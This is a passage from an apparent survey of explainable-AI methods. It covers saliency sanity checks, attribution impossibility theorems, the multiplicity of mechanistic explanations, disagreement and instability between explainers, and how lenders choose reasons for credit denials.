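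They randomised the weights in three ways: all at once, one layer at a time, and cumulatively from the output layer to the input layer. In a companion test, they trained a second network on shuffled labels. This network can memorise its training examples but does no better than chance on new ones, so its explanations should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, which works like the plain gradient but discards negative values as it passes back through each ReLU unit, gave almost the same heatmap however much of the network was random. Its heatmaps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which outlines the objects in a picture without using any model.

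The heatmaps from integrated gradients and Gradient × Input still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of the network had been randomized, and the ranking of pixels by absolute value stayed similar. But when pixels were ranked by signed value, the rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The outline persisted partly because both methods multiply by the input. In a picture of a white digit on black, every background pixel is 0 and gets zero attribution whatever the weights are, so the digit's shape remains visible.

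The verdict of a randomisation test can depend on the similarity measure. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) ran the test on an image model that produces its own heatmaps. After full randomisation, the new heatmaps had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the old ones, which looks like a clear failure. But the top 10% of image patches overlapped by only 0.109, about the 0.10 expected by chance. Cosine similarity is high for any two smooth maps of positive numbers. For example, (0.9, 1.0, 1.1) and (1.1, 1.0, 0.9) have a cosine similarity of 0.987, even though they rank the three features in opposite orders.

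Scoring conventions can also affect the results. In *Playing the network backward* (2026), LIME and KernelSHAP produced constant heatmaps for a fully randomised network because its output no longer depended on the image patches they switched on and off. The paper sets the similarity to 0 in such cases, which is the best possible score.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the choice of images affects the outcome of a sanity check. It used pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. A good heatmap had to highlight that object, and nothing would lead a random network's heatmap to favour it. On these pictures, both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient passed. Chaszczewicz (2023) concludes in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* that a failure does not prove that an explainer ignores the weights in general. It may only mean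 that, for a certain task, the network's design is enough to produce something that looks like an explanation.

Passing both tests is also weak evidence. Sarpong and Commey point out that an explainer can pass them and still be uninformative. In the extreme, an explainer that returned a code calculated from the weights would give every model its own explanation, but nobody would learn anything from it. Greater uniqueness to the model can even be a fault, because two networks with different weights can compute the same function, and an explanation of how the output depends on the inputs should then be the same for both.

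*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes using random networks as a statistical control. The title refers to a study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. Researchers would run their method on both the trained network and randomised copies, and trust a finding only if it is clearly stronger in the trained network. For probes, which are small classifiers trained to read information from a network's internal activations, this comparison removed some false discoveries and made many effects substantially smaller. It also measures how much of a finding depends on training, which is more informative than a pass or fail.

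### Different models with the same attribution

Random weights usually produce a very different model. Two models that differ only in the respect a user cares about are harder for an explainer to tell apart. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on how well a large family of attributions can do this.

The theorem covers attributions that are complete and linear. An attribution is complete if its values add up to f(x) minus the average output over the baseline distribution. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

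Suppose a user wants to know how the output responds when feature j moves by up to δ from its current value. Let g0 and g1 be two possible responses, such as rising and falling. The theorem makes two assumptions:

- Feature j can move beyond this range in both directions, and the baseline gives some probability to values outside the range.
- The possible models include those that follow g0 or g1 within the range and are piecewise linear outside it.

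The user looks at the attribution and guesses g0 or g1, perhaps with some randomness. Specificity is the lowest probability of a correct guess over all models that follow g0, and sensitivity is the lowest probability over all models that follow g1. The theorem states that, for every complete and linear attribution and every way of guessing from it,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A coin toss reaches this limit, with a specificity and a sensitivity of 1/2 each, so in the worst case the attribution is no better than guessing.

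The proof constructs models that behave differently near the input but receive the same attribution. In a version with one feature, t, the input is t = 0, the baseline is t = 1, and the range of interest runs from −1/2 to 1/2. One model outputs t up to t = 1/2 and 1 − t after that. The other outputs the negative of this. Near the input, the first model's output rises with t and the second's falls. Both models output 0 at t = 0 and at t = 1, so completeness requires an attribution of 0 for both.

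The same construction can give both models any attribution φ. Each model stays unchanged within the range, and its line bends outside the range so that the output at the baseline is −φ. The attribution is then 0 − (−φ) = φ for both models. With more features, linearity allows the same construction for one feature at a time.

An attribution of zero therefore doesn't imply that a feature has no effect nearby, and a positive attribution doesn't imply that increasing the feature would raise the output. This matters to a rejected applicant who wants to know whether a higher income would help. The plain gradient is correct in the example, since it is 1 for one model and −1 for the other. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it can always be used to determine whether the output is sensitive to a feature over a small enough range.

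Every complete and linear method, including SHAP and integrated gradients, gives the theorem's constructed models the same attribution, so the theorem does not prove that explainers must disagree. It also does not make those attributions false, since the attribution of 0 in the example correctly reflects that the output at the input equals the output at the baseline. The user's mistake is to read the 0 as a fact about small changes to the input.

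The theorem concerns the worst case, which may be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran tests on trained networks, ten for each of five tabular and three image datasets. In almost every experiment, SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing, both at predicting whether increasing a feature would raise the output and at detecting features with a large local effect. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but on images no method did much better than chance.

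*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* found that stronger assumptions about the model can help. SHAP values rule out no pattern of predictions when the model could be any decision tree, but they rule some out when the tree is shallow enough. Collecting a finite number of explanations instead of one doesn't remove the problem. Gradients are uninformative when the model could be any differentiable function. This is compatible with their success in Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, because a gradient fixes the slope at the input but not the output anywhere else.

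Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model on enough altered inputs to answer it. They estimate that it takes roughly 20,000 runs to detect with over 90% probability whether small changes to ten pixels affect the output, even if one knows a limit on how fast the output can change.

### Many explanations that meet the same standard

So far, the explainer has stayed fixed while the input, decision or model varied. One can instead fix all of these, state what counts as a valid explanation, and count the explanations that qualify. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) does this for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network by identifying the algorithm inside it.

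Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network can build XOR from simpler logical operations in several ways. For instance, it could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or check separately for each of the two input combinations that make XOR 1. A mechanistic explanation is a claim that the network uses a particular algorithm and that certain neurons carry out its steps.

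The network is so small that Méloux and colleagues could search it exhaustively. They followed two strategies that researchers use on larger networks.

Starting from the network, they looked for circuits, which are parts of the network that compute XOR by themselves, and found 85 that made no errors. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit by assigning every neuron a logical operation that matched its activity. They found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 across all the circuits.

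They started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons whose activity matched each algorithm's intermediate steps. They tested each match by changing a step in the algorithm, making the corresponding change in the network, and checking that the outputs still agreed. Both algorithms passed perfectly, with 159 different ways of mapping their steps to the network.

As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 under the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 under the second. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping. Training a network to compute several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four functions.

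Some of these explanations may be more alike than the totals suggest, because the search did not require circuits to be minimal, so one valid circuit can contain another. However, Méloux and colleagues report that preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good enough reason to reject a completely different algorithm.

### Does a standard need a single answer?

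The case for requiring a single valid explanation is strongest when explanations claim to describe what happens inside the network. Two explanations that assign different roles to the same neuron seem to conflict, and a standard that accepts both does not settle which is right. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds the practical concern that explanations that fit the observed cases equally well may give very different predictions for new ones. Méloux and colleagues also mention a psychological motive, since people tend to want a single coherent account and feel they have not understood something without one.

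Pluralists reply that an explanation only has to serve its purpose. Two explanations can both be useful if each lets people predict and control the network's behaviour. Méloux and colleagues cite a precedent in physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Explanations may also differ because they answer different questions, but Méloux and colleagues ruled this out in their experiments by fixing the question in advance.

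The reply works well for rationales, since the sets {1, 2} and {1, 3} are both sufficient for approval and don't contradict each other. It works less well for claims about mechanisms, though two such claims can both be true if the network contains backup routes.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore separates two reasons why several explanations may pass. In underspecification, there is too little evidence to choose between them, and narrowing the class of acceptable explanations can help. In overdetermination, the system has several routes, each enough to produce the behaviour, and researchers need more targeted interventions to find them. The approval rule is overdetermined at (1, 1, 1), which a targeted intervention reveals by removing conditions 2 and 3 together.

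*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) extends the question to language models and proves that several circuits with little overlap can all be faithful to the same task. The number of possible circuits grows so fast with network size that some very different ones must produce almost the same internal result. The small difference between them doesn't change the model's decision if its top output leads the others by a large enough margin.

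Researchers have reached different conclusions about how much the choice of circuit matters. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) studied Pythia language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found that circuits with different structures carried out the same function, so the choice might be harmless. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), which considers explanations filed as evidence, found that its circuits were not functionally interchangeable. A company could then choose the circuit that suited it and still meet the standard.

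*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) suggests that uniqueness varies from case to case. It tested every subset of each group of neurons that supposedly explains a language model's answer. Alternative explanations were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. A count from tiny XOR networks is therefore a poor guide to how many explanations a given answer will have, but alternative explanations clearly occur in larger models too.

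Requiring exactly one valid explanation in every case seems too strict, because it would rule out a true account of any system with backup routes. It is more reasonable to require anyone who presents one explanation to check whether others meet the same standard, and to report any that would lead to a different conclusion.

### Varying with the model but not with the explainer

One might combine these ideas by proposing that explanations should vary with the model and the decision, but not with the explainer. Distinguishability between explainers would then be zero, and any difference between two explanations would reflect a difference in the model or the decision.

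The approval rule shows why this is attractive. Its Shapley values at (1, 1, 1) change to (1, 0, 0) if we switch to occlusion, or if we keep the Shapley value and switch to the rule "approve if condition 1 holds". Someone who receives (1, 0, 0) without the name of the explainer can't tell whether conditions 2 and 3 are irrelevant or can substitute for each other.

However, the proposal doesn't guarantee a good explanation. If every explainer returned the decision along with the same code calculated from the model's weights, the explanations would vary as the proposal requires without explaining the decision.

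It is also too strong. Occlusion and the Shapley value correctly answer different questions about condition 2, so making them agree would mean giving up one of those questions. Similarly, requiring explanations to vary with every change in the model would penalise an explainer for giving the same explanation for two networks that compute the same function.

The proposal works better if the question is fixed first. Once people agree on the output, the baseline and the value function, and want an attribution that satisfies Shapley's axioms, only one answer is correct. Only the model or the input should then change the answer, and any mark an explainer leaves is an error. KernelSHAP's larger error on the AND of ten features, compared with Shapley value sampling, was such a mark.

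Fixing the question may not be enough to make a rationale unique. Two explainers asked for a minimal sufficient rationale can correctly return {1, 2} and {1, 3}. They have to agree only if the question asks for the complete list of minimal sufficient rationales.

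## Choosing between explainers that disagree

People often have to act on explanations before anyone has agreed on exactly what the explanations should show. A loan officer may have explanations of the same denial from LIME and SHAP, but no correct explanation to compare them with. The officer could trust only what the explainers agree on, ask for a model on which they agree more often, average their results, or pick the explainer that best fits the purpose.

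### Agreement as evidence

Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, argue that agreement between explainers is a reason to trust an explanation. They borrow the idea from the philosophy of science, where a result is more credible if several methods with different weaknesses all produce it. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody knows the correct explanation of an opaque model's decision, so people can't check an explanation against it.
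2. Explainers such as LIME, SHAP and heatmaps are prone to different errors.
3. If explainers with different errors give the same explanation, that explanation is unlikely to be an artefact of any one of them.
4. Agreement therefore makes an explanation more credible, and nobody should rely on an explanation that other suitable explainers contradict.

They call this kind of agreement explanatory robustness. For a case z and two explainers E1 and E2, it requires

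d(E1(z), T(E2(z))) < ε,

where T converts the second explanation into the same form as the first, d measures the distance between them, and ε is a tolerance that depends on the context.

Schuster and Boge add two conditions. The explainers must have the same goal, so comparing an explanation of one decision with an explanation of the whole model doesn't count. They must also usually give different explanations for very different cases. Two explainers that just outline the main object in every photograph would always agree but would fail the second condition.

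Schuster and Boge concede that all explainers may agree and still be wrong. To reduce this risk, they require each explainer to explain similar cases similarly and different cases differently before anyone compares it with others. They cite a comparison of many explainers in which none fully met the first requirement. They also accept that consistency does not guarantee correctness. Existing studies show that failing such consistency tests makes explanations less trustworthy, but not how often explanations that pass are right.

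The argument depends heavily on the second premise. Suppose two explainers each report whether a higher income would help an applicant, and each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, they are both right 64% of the time and both wrong 4% of the time, so when they agree they are right 94% of the time. If the second explainer repeats the first one's answer half the time, their accuracy when they agree falls to 86%. If they always make the same errors, it is 80%, the same as for one explainer alone.

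Popular explainers share many sources of error. LIME and KernelSHAP, for example, can both go wrong when the model behaves oddly on incomplete inputs, and Slack and colleagues built models for which both give misleading explanations. The two explainers' close agreement on photographs in the study by Krishna and colleagues is therefore weaker evidence of their accuracy than it looks. For the approval rule, integrated gradients and the Shapley value must agree mathematically, so running both only checks for calculation errors.

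Choosing explainers with less in common makes it more likely that they measure different things. For the approval at (1, 1, 1), occlusion gives (1, 0, 0) and the Shapley value gives (2/3, 1/6, 1/6). The largest difference between their attributions is 1/3, so they agree under a limit of 1/2 and disagree under a limit of 1/4, though both are correct in either case. The fourth step of the argument is therefore too strong unless "the same goal" means the same quantity. If it does, the explainers differ only in how they estimate that quantity, and their agreement can't show that it was the right one to estimate.

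Agreement between explainers that measure different quantities suggests that the model behaves simply enough near the input for the choice of explainer to make little difference, as it would for a linear model with a zero baseline. This is useful to know about the model, but it does not independently confirm the explanations.

### Training a model so that explainers agree

Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, treat agreement as something to build into a model. Ordinary training adjusts a network to reduce its prediction errors. Their method, PEAR, also rewards the network when two explainers give similar attributions. In effect, training minimises

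L = (1 − λ) × prediction loss − λ × [μs + (1 − μ)p],

where s is the correlation between the two explainers' rankings and p is the correlation between their attributions. The weight λ sets how much agreement matters compared with accuracy, and μ sets how much rankings matter compared with sizes. The paper prints a plus sign before the second term, but the correlations have to lower the loss if training is to increase them.

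The method needs explainers whose results change smoothly as the network changes, so the researchers used the plain gradient and integrated gradients. They replaced exact ranks, which jump from one whole number to the next, with a smooth approximation. They trained small networks on Bank Marketing, California Housing and Electricity, three tabular datasets with six or seven features each.

Agreement was measured as the share of feature pairs that two explainers put in the same order. On California Housing, with λ = 0.5, agreement between the plain gradient and integrated gradients rose from 87% to 96% on cases outside the training data. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, neither of which was used in training, rose from 56% to 79%. On Electricity, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On all three datasets, the networks remained more accurate than a linear model.

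To check whether the explainers now agreed on uninformative explanations, the researchers also added random features with no predictive value and counted how often one appeared among an explanation's top five. For LIME on Electricity, this share fell from 11.8% with ordinary training to 9.1% with PEAR. For SmoothGrad on Bank Marketing, it fell from 43.1% to less than 1%. The explanations had evidently not become meaningless, but this test can't detect a wrong ranking of the features that do matter.

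PEAR made the networks closer to linear, which would make many explainers agree more. But when the researchers made other networks similarly linear through weight decay, a standard technique that keeps a network's weights small, agreement hardly improved. So linearity alone doesn't explain the gains in agreement.

The main objection to this approach is that it changes the model rather than the explainers. For example, if we replace the approval rule with "approve if condition 1 holds", occlusion, the Shapley value and the linear fit all return (1, 0, 0) at (1, 1, 1), and the only minimal sufficient rationale is {1}. The explainers agree, but the new rule also approves applicants who meet only condition 1, and its explanations don't show why the old rule approved anyone.

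Schwarzschild and colleagues acknowledge that agreement alone doesn't make a model more interpretable. They argue that it makes the choice of explainer matter less, which is true and useful if people will use the retrained model. They also suggest treating agreement as a sanity check, but it is a much weaker check once the model has been trained to pass it. PEAR is best seen as a way to choose a model that is easier to explain but somewhat less accurate.

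### Rankings that change when the model is retrained

A single explainer can also contradict itself when someone retrains the model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of features can avoid this problem completely when features are collinear, meaning strongly correlated with each other. Let φj(f) be the importance of feature j in model f, such as the average size of its SHAP values over many cases. They consider three properties of a ranking:

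- It is faithful if it puts feature j above feature k whenever φj(f) > φk(f).
- It is stable if it is the same for every model that the training procedure could produce.
- It is total if it puts every pair of features in order, without ties. The paper calls this property "complete", but it has nothing to do with additive completeness.

The theorem assumes that, for two collinear features such as income and debt ratio, training can produce one model in which income is more important and another in which the debt ratio is. Suppose a ranking were total, stable and faithful. Because it is total, it ranks one of the two features higher, say income. Because it is stable, it also ranks income higher for the second model. But the debt ratio is more important in that model, so a faithful ranking has to rank the debt ratio higher, which is a contradiction. If the ranking put the debt ratio higher instead,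 the same contradiction would arise for the first model.

The proof holds for any measure of importance, and Caraker and colleagues checked it in the proof assistant Lean. It is short because the assumption already contains most of the conclusion. The assumption is plausible for near-duplicate features, since small random differences in training can decide which of them a model relies on, but correlation alone isn't enough to justify it.

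Rankings become unstable when features are both correlated and similarly important. In a dataset of breast tumours, two measurements with a correlation of 0.98 swapped places in the ranking 48% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Two others with a correlation of 0.82 swapped only 2% of the time, because one was clearly more important. In a dataset of 32,581 loans, all three correlated pairs were stable for the same reason.

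To see how common this is, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 gradient-boosted tree models on each of 77 public datasets, changing only the random seed. They counted a dataset as unstable if at least one correlated pair of features appeared in its less common order in more than 10% of the models. Fifty-two datasets (68%) were unstable, including 40 of the 43 with at least 20 features.

The 68% figure counts every dataset with at least one unstable pair of features, and a dataset with many features has many pairs, so much of a counted dataset's ranking may still be reliable. The paper argues that the true share is probably higher because 20 models can miss real instability, but it gives the survey's power to detect instability as about 60% in one passage and 32% in another. Chance can also raise the count. A pair that truly swaps in 5% of models would exceed the 10% threshold about 8% of the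 time, and a large dataset may contain many such pairs.

The theorem and the survey concern rankings for a whole model, but a simulation in the same paper suggests that explanations of single decisions have the same problem. The simulation used 10,000 loan applications with five correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonus, and 25 models that differed only through retraining. For 43.2% of the 6,602 denied applicants, the main reason given for the denial depended on which model produced the explanation.

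This instability also limits what agreement between explainers can show. Two explainers may correctly agree that one model relies mainly on salary, yet retraining could produce a model that relies mainly on bonuses. Caraker and colleagues compared SHAP with permutation importance, which scrambles a feature's values and measures the effect. Of the 180 pairs of tumour measurements that were unstable under SHAP, 175 were also unstable under permutation importance. About 164 would be expected by chance, because permutation importance was unstable for 91% of all pairs. The correlation of 0.46 between the two methods' swap rates is better evidence that their instabilities share a cause.

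### Averaging over models and averaging over explainers

Caraker and colleagues propose giving up a total ranking. Their method, DASH, trains M models in the same way but with different seeds and averages each feature's importance:

average importance of j = (1/M) × [φj(f1) + ... + φj(fM)].

If two features are truly interchangeable, their averages approach the same value as M grows, and the method reports a tie. If one is more important on average, enough models will reveal it. For a 5% risk of getting the order wrong, the number needed is about

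M = 2.71 × σ²/Δ²,

where Δ is the gap between the two features' average importance and σ is the standard deviation of the difference from model to model. If σ is twice Δ, 11 models are enough.

Closely matched features need many more models. For the tumour measurements with a correlation of 0.98, the formula gives about 120. The paper reports that the swap rate fell from 44.8% with one model to 29.8% with averages of 25 and 0% with averages of 50. The 0% is probably an artefact, because the researchers had only 50 models. If they drew them without repetition, every average of 50 contained the same models.

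The average describes what the training procedure tends to produce, which may differ from what any particular model does. A scientist who wants to know which measurements help predict cancer should probably prefer the average. Someone debugging a model already in use needs to know what that model relies on, even if retraining would change it. Caraker and colleagues recommend reporting the single model's SHAP values in such cases, with a warning that they are unstable.

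Averaging over explainers is quite different. Averaging Shapley values over models, or LIME's results over random seeds, combines repeated measurements of one quantity, so the result has a clear meaning. Occlusion, the Shapley value and the linear fit measure three different quantities. For the approval at (1, 1, 1), their average is

[(1, 0, 0) + (2/3, 1/6, 1/6) + (3/4, 1/4, 1/4)]/3 = (29/36, 5/36, 5/36).

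The value 29/36 matches none of those quantities. It also depends on which explainers are included. Adding integrated gradients, which gives the same answer as the Shapley value here, would in effect count the Shapley value twice.

Such a mixture could still be useful if it did well on a test that matters. If the test removes each of the seven sets of conditions equally often, the mixture's infidelity is 0.087, which is lower than that of occlusion or the Shapley value but higher than the linear fit's 0.071. Anyone who knows which test matters would do better to choose the explainer that does best on it.

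### Choosing reasons for a credit denial

American lenders face this choice when they reject an applicant. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, they must send a notice giving the "principal reasons". The regulator's official interpretation requires these reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. It doesn't prescribe a method for selecting the reasons, and lenders don't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

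Shanklin and colleagues examine how far this setting can determine the choice of explanation. The regulator withdrew its guidance on notices for decisions made by complex algorithms in 2025 and changed other parts of Regulation B in 2026, but the duty to give accurate reasons remained in force.

Their case study is a procedure by Nair and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo. It groups related features into factors that an applicant can understand, such as credit history. It then compares the applicant with an approved reference profile and uses Shapley values to divide the difference in their scores among the factors. The score is the log-odds of default, so a higher score is worse. The factors with the largest values become the reasons in the notice.

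Shanklin and colleagues argue that the setting justifies a reference close to the approval threshold. The notice has to explain why the lender denied the application instead of approving it. The official interpretation gives two example methods, one of which compares applicants with those at or slightly above the passing score. This comparison also helps applicants see where they fell short. The procedure allows such a reference, but Nair and colleagues illustrated the procedure with a much stronger profile, at the favourable 75th percentile on every feature.

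The reference can easily change the main reason. Suppose a lender gives one point per $1,000 of income and one per year of credit history, and requires 48 points. An applicant with $40,000 of income and 2 years of history has 42 points.

| Reference profile | Points lost on income | Points lost on credit history | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barely approved: $45,000 and 3 years | 5 | 1 | Income |
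| Strong: $50,000 and 15 years | 10 | 13 | Credit history |

The comparison with the strong profile is correct, but it could lead the applicant to wait for a longer credit history when $6,000 more income would be enough.

The setting doesn't determine how to treat factors that act together. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit raise the applicant's score by 4, but only when they occur together. Missed payments independently raise it by 3, and recent credit inquiries by 2.5.

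| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in score if only this factor is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of available credit | 2 | 4 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would list missed payments and recent inquiries, but correcting either of the other factors would help the applicant more. The notice would give the applicant no reason to check the record of credit use for mistakes.

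Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would fix this example but fail in others. For example, a penalty might apply whenever either of two factors is bad. If both are bad, correcting only one changes nothing, so neither would appear in the notice. Occlusion misses conditions 2 and 3 of the approval rule for the same reason. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that dividing joint effects and pointing applicants to useful corrections are both legitimate aims, and that a lender who uses the Shapley ranking has to justify putting the division of joint effects ahead of useful corrections.

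How the lender groups features also matters. If it combined credit history and credit use into one factor, that factor would get all 4 points and become the main reason. The choice of factors therefore needs justification as much as the choice of explainer does.

The accuracy requirement also applies to averaging over models. Caraker and colleagues suggest that an average ranking gives lenders a defensible basis for these notices. But usually only one model denied the applicant. If that model relied mainly on salary and the average ranks bonuses first, the notice may give a reason that was not the main one for the denial. An average would be appropriate if the lender also decided by averaging the models' predictions.

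### Explanations that suit the provider

A lender may also choose an explanation because it is convenient. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, by Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, discusses how organisations could exploit disagreement between explainers without altering the model or its data. They could switch explainers, change an explainer's settings, or rerun a randomised explainer until it gives an answer they like. If an explainer named race as the main factor in 80% of its runs, a lender who wanted a different answer would get one after five runs on average.

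Their main illustration uses counterfactual explanations, which describe changes to an application that would have reversed the decision. They compared different algorithms' explanations for one rejected applicant from an Australian credit dataset. One changed only whether the applicant had a bank account, another changed only the applicant's other investments, and a third changed all 14 features. By switching algorithms, a lender could get any feature into the explanation. Some algorithms also let the user choose which features may appear, so a lender could keep race out of every explanation.

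Goethals and colleagues see three main motives for a provider to choose the explanation that suits it: avoiding liability, promoting its beliefs and increasing profit. A bank could hide discrimination by telling a rejected applicant, truthfully, that a higher income would have secured the loan. An employer could suggest easy changes to favoured applicants and tell older ones to change things they can't. A recruitment site could tell a rejected candidate to learn Python because it earns money from advertising Python courses.

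These scenarios are hypothetical, so they don't show how often such manipulation happens. But they show why checking that an explanation is true may not be enough, since the selected explanation can be technically correct. The risk depends on whether the two sides want the same thing. A company debugging its own model has little reason to choose a misleading explanation, but a bank facing a discrimination complaint has a reason to. Several explanations can even help applicants if the bank shares them all.

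Goethals and colleagues want governments to agree on which explainer to use in which situation, with independent audits and input from the people affected. In the meantime, they would require providers to disclose the explainer and its settings, and they recommend readable models for high-stakes decisions. Fixing the explainer in advance would stop a lender from choosing a new one for each applicant. But a lender that makes this choice itself can still pick the explainer that generally makes it look best, which is a good reason to have someone else choose.

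### What practitioners check and what they could report

Many people who use explainers in good faith have little to guide their choice. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had worked with explainers. Respondents could give more than one answer to many of the questions.

| Answer | Share of the 34 respondents |
|---|---|
| Chose a method because it was easy to implement or well documented | 52.9% |
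| Chose a method because it was popular | 47.1% |
| Chose a method because rigorous research supported it | 29.4% |
| Compared explanations with expert knowledge | 44.1% |
| Used quantitative metrics | 35.3% |
| Did not evaluate faithfulness, or assumed it | 23.5% |
| Did not know how to check an explanation's quality | 44.1% |

The last figure represents 15 people, so it is at best a rough guide to how common the problem is. The most common check, comparison with expert knowledge, is weak because it tests plausibility rather than faithfulness. About three-quarters of the respondents still found explainers at least moderately helpful.

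Moshkovitz and colleagues attribute the disagreement to researchers producing methods faster than they define what the methods are for. They had a language model classify 617 papers on explainability from three major machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. It classified 77% as proposing a new method and only 11% as formally defining what an explanation should achieve. The researchers checked 25 of the model's answers and agreed with 88% of them, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but such errors would not easily explain so large a gap.

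Better reporting would help people judge an explanation even when they can't agree on the best explainer. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions. The table applies the checklist to the Shapley values of the approval rule.

| What to report | For the approval at (1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|
| 1. The model and the output explained | The approval rule, with output 1 for approval |
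| 2. What counts as a feature, and any rescaling for display | Three conditions, no rescaling |
| 3. The baseline | (0, 0, 0) |
| 4. What it means for a feature to be absent | The condition takes its baseline value |
| 5. The path or sampling method | All six orders of adding the conditions |
| 6. The axioms that the explainer does and does not satisfy | All four Shapley axioms |
| 7. Approximation error, number of samples and random seeds | Exact calculation, no sampling |
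| 8. A sanity check that the explanation depends on the model | The attribution changes to (1, 0, 0) if the rule becomes "approve if condition 1 holds" |
| 9. One measure of faithfulness and one of stability | Infidelity of 0.095 when the test removes each set equally often; the attribution changes to (1/2, 1/2, 0) if condition 3 does not hold |
| 10. Known weaknesses that apply | Does not show that conditions 2 and 3 can replace each other |

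With this information, a reader could reproduce the attribution and see why occlusion gives a different one. The checklist would also have shown readers that the credit example used a strong reference profile. It doesn't specify which explainer to use, and Sarpong and Commey offer it as a proposal rather than an established standard.

It also has gaps. The seventh item covers randomness in the explainer but not in model training. In one of the paper's examples, a credit model, income and debt ratio have a correlation of 0.71. The example includes an exact calculation with no sampling error and a warning about the correlation, but no information on whether the two features would swap places after retraining.

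A lender could also complete all ten items after trying many explainers and keeping the most convenient result. To make this harder, the report could list every explainer and setting the lender tried on the case. Shanklin and colleagues recommend that anyone reporting a faithfulness measure justify the choices behind it. Lenders could also justify their choice of explainer, ideally before they see the reasons it produces.
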